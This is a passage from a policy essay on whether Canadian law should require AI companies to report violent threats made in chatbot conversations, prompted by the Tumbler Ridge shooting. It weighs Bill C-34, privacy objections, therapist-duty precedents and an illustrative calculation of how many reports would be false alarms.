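British Columbia wants the bill to go further. In a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026), Niki Sharma, then attorney general, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of the "clear national reporting threshold" she had asked for. In another statement, the province questioned what "teeth" the Commission would have and asked how Ottawa would enforce the guidelines.

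None of this is close to taking effect. Members of Parliament began the second-reading debate on 21 October, and the heritage committee started hearings in November. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. The committee has mostly debated a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech.

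The regulator would take longer. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who said the government itself estimated that it would be 12 to 18 months or more before the Commission could make rules or issue guidance. If the bill became law in the spring of 2027, the guidelines on calling the RCMP might not exist until late 2028. After the Follman article, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

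### The case for a legal duty

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that the Tumbler Ridge shooting showed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats. Marple now helps run Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. He said governments had not come close to giving anyone independent authority over these companies, despite warnings from many experts.

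His point about incentives is strong. A company that reports a customer risks a complaint, a lawsuit and a news story about how closely it reads people's chats. If it stays silent, the danger falls mostly on strangers. A legal duty to report, backed by penalties, would shift some of that risk back to the company. It would also bind every company equally, so none could attract users by promising never to call the police. Employees who pressed for a call to the police, as some did in June 2025, could tell their managers that the law required it.

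OpenAI has offered something weaker. O'Leary wrote in February that the company would welcome working with the government and industry on "best practices" for referrals. Companies could choose whether to follow them, and Marple's objection would still apply.

But compulsory reporting achieves little if the threshold stays the same. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, said in February that Parliament could set a baseline for reporting, but that it would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). If Parliament had written "credible and imminent" into law in 2024, OpenAI's leaders could have made the same decision in 2025 and defended it as lawful.

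Penalties might still have changed the decision. If a company could be fined heavily for failing to report but not for a mistaken report made in good faith, its lawyers would advise it to report doubtful cases. Supporters of a duty to report want that result, and privacy advocates fear it.

### The privacy objection

Meredith Whittaker is president of Signal, a messaging service whose encryption prevents the company from reading users' messages. She discussed the case in March on a podcast, Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026). Whittaker has argued for years that nobody can build a system for scanning private messages that only well-meaning people will use, and that Signal would leave a country before it weakened its encryption. According to the podcast's introduction, the drawback is that illegal activity is almost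 certainly taking place on Signal and Whittaker has no way of knowing about it.

Her argument is strong against a duty to search conversations. Such a duty would in effect outlaw a chatbot as private as Signal, because its maker could not read the conversations it had to check. Her argument is weaker against a duty to report what a company has already read. OpenAI scans conversations now, and its staff saw the shooter's messages in June 2025. Not calling the police did not restore the shooter's privacy from OpenAI, though it did keep the messages from the state, which has powers over people that OpenAI lacks.

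Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, makes a more specific legal objection in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026). He points out that the earlier online harms bill deliberately exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content. In 2021, the government had proposed proactive monitoring and rapid reports to the police, and critics warned that companies would report too much and monitor lawful speech. The government later added the limits. Geist finds it hard to see how typing something to a chatbot differs from putting it in a search, a text or an email.

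A phone company only carries texts, whereas OpenAI's product was the other party to the shooter's conversations, so OpenAI has more responsibility for what happens in them. But this doesn't make the user's messages any less private, and people tell chatbots things they would not put in an email.

Bill C-34 answers only part of Geist's concern. It still says that companies don't have to search proactively for harmful content, but its exemption for private messaging covers social media and other online services, not chatbots. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a civil-liberties group, argues in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that the duty to interrupt dangerous conversations will force companies to monitor every conversation anyway. He expects companies to send "false positives" to the police to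 avoid heavy fines, and users to stop asking about crime, extremism or their own mental health.

Neilson is right that a chatbot can't interrupt a user who threatens violence unless something recognises the threat. But the model already processes every message to answer it, and it could interrupt the user without anyone reading the chat or any record leaving the company. He also suggests that the RCMP might count as a crisis service to which companies must refer conversations, but the bill requires the chatbot to direct the user towards help, which is different from sending the conversation to somebody else. His prediction about over-reporting is more convincing, because companies would set their reporting criteria under a regulator that could fine them for other failures.

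Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told The Logic that after events like Tumbler Ridge, safety always seems to outweigh privacy, and that governments with the power to demand personal information keep finding reasons to use it. A reporting duty written for mass shootings could later grow to cover drugs, protests or immigration. Even if Parliament limits the duty to threats of death or serious injury, a later Parliament can remove the limit.

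A duty to report would also face a constitutional challenge in court. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights at issue. When a company volunteers a conversation to the police, courts generally don't treat the company as searching on the state's behalf. That position is much harder to defend if the law compels the company to hand over the conversation without a warrant. A duty limited to grave threats would have the best chance of surviving.

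*An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) instead proposes requiring companies to publish their safety policies, their rules for escalating a case, and yearly figures on government demands for user data. This would barely affect users' privacy, but companies would still decide whether to report each case, as OpenAI did in June 2025.

### Are AI companies like therapists?

Therapists in California have had a duty to protect people their patients threaten since the *Tarasoff* ruling half a century ago. The leading Canadian case is *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man accused of a violent sexual assault told a psychiatrist hired by his defence lawyer about a plan to kidnap and kill sex workers in a part of Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the psychiatrist could reveal this, even though lawyer-client privilege, one of the strongest protections in Canadian law, covered the interview.

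The court looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious injury, and imminence. To count as imminent, a threat had to create a sense of urgency, but the urgency could relate to some time in the future, so the harm did not have to be about to happen. OpenAI might have decided differently in June 2025 if it had read "imminent" that way.

*Smith v. Jones* allowed the psychiatrist to speak but did not establish a general duty to do so, which means it supports compulsory reporting less than *Tarasoff* does. On the published evidence, the shooter's first account would also have been a borderline case under *Smith v. Jones*, because she asked about a real shopping mall and a court might or might not treat the people in a mall as an identifiable group.

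Like a therapist, an AI company can learn of a danger that nobody else knows about, from a person who expected privacy. But a therapist can ask a patient what he meant, and can try treatment or a hospital before calling the police. OpenAI's reviewers could not question the shooter without revealing that they were reading her messages. A therapist also hears threats in the course of treating patients, while a company's staff normally see them only because software searched for them.

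That last difference suggests that an AI company's duty should begin when a human reviewer has read the conversation. *Tarasoff* applies to what a therapist has learned, and no court has told therapists to search their patients' diaries.

Requiring therapists to warn of threats, as in *Tarasoff*, may increase violence. The economist Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared U.S. states that introduced duties to warn at different times and found that mandatory ones raised homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that dangerous patients stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists stopped taking them on. This is a single study of a different profession, and other changes in those states may have affected the result. But a reporting rule for AI companies could have a similar effect, because someone who knows that a chatbot's maker reports threats can instead run a freely available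 model on a home computer, where no company could report them.

### How many reports would be false alarms?

Even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms when it searches a huge population for something rare. The following numbers are illustrative, except for the number of users, which is about what OpenAI reports.

Suppose 120 of 1.2 billion weekly users are planning an attack. Software catches 99% of them, about 119 people, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is 1.2 million people. Human reviewers then check every flag and keep 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, which leaves about 107 real cases and 12,000 false ones. Roughly one in 113 of the resulting police reports would concern someone planning an attack.

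Different assumptions change the result a great deal:

| Assumption | Real cases reported | False cases reported | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 107 | 12,000 | 1 in 113 |
| No human review | 119 | 1.2 million | 1 in 10,100 |
| Only 12 people are planning an attack | 11 | 12,000 | 1 in 1,120 |
| Software catches only half of the planners | 54 | 12,000 | 1 in 223 |
| 1,200 people are planning an attack | 1,069 | 12,000 | 1 in 12 |
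| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 107 | 1,200 | 1 in 12 |
| 1,200 planners, software wrongly flags 0.01%, reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 1,069 | 120 | 9 in 10 |

Human review makes the largest difference of any step, but the example may overstate its accuracy. The harmless conversations that software flags are the ones that look most like real threats, so reviewers could easily mistake 5% of them for real threats, which would mean 60,000 false cases.

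If 1.5% of the users were in Canada, Canadian police would receive 180 of the 12,000 false cases, and forces across the country could probably check that many. Without human review, they would receive 18,000, and the real cases would be very hard to find among them. The coverage includes no estimate from the RCMP of how many reports it could handle. Experience with child abuse reports is discouraging, since researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that U.S. police were struggling to pick out the urgent ones from the many they received.

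One in 113 may still be worth acting on. Many people would accept 112 needless checks to find one person planning a massacre if the police only searched their own records and made a telephone call, but far fewer would if armed officers came to the door. Some of the false cases would also involve people who were suicidal or in other trouble, and a careful visit could help them, but a careless one could do serious harm.

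The calculation is much less informative about the shooter's first account, because one in 113 is an average over every case that survives a single review. In her case, some employees had also urged their leaders to call the police. Suppose staff urge a call ten times as often when a user really is planning an attack as when the user is harmless. The chance that such a case is real then rises from one in 113 to about one in 12. If they urge a call 50 times as often, the chance is nearly one in three. The RCMP could have raised the estimate further by checking her name against its own records.

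Those multipliers are guesses, and OpenAI could replace them with measured figures. It knows how many other accounts its staff argued over in the same way, and the police could find out how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. If only one in a thousand did, the leaders' caution would look more reasonable than it does now.

A sensible duty would therefore apply to the small number of cases that trained reviewers have read and consider a serious threat to life, whether or not an attack seems imminent. It would protect companies that report in good faith and require all companies to record each decision not to report, so that a regulator could inspect it. The main weakness is that a company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer conversations. Parliament could prevent this by requiring companies to look for threats, but that would mean ordering the mass monitoring that Whittaker and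 Geist oppose.
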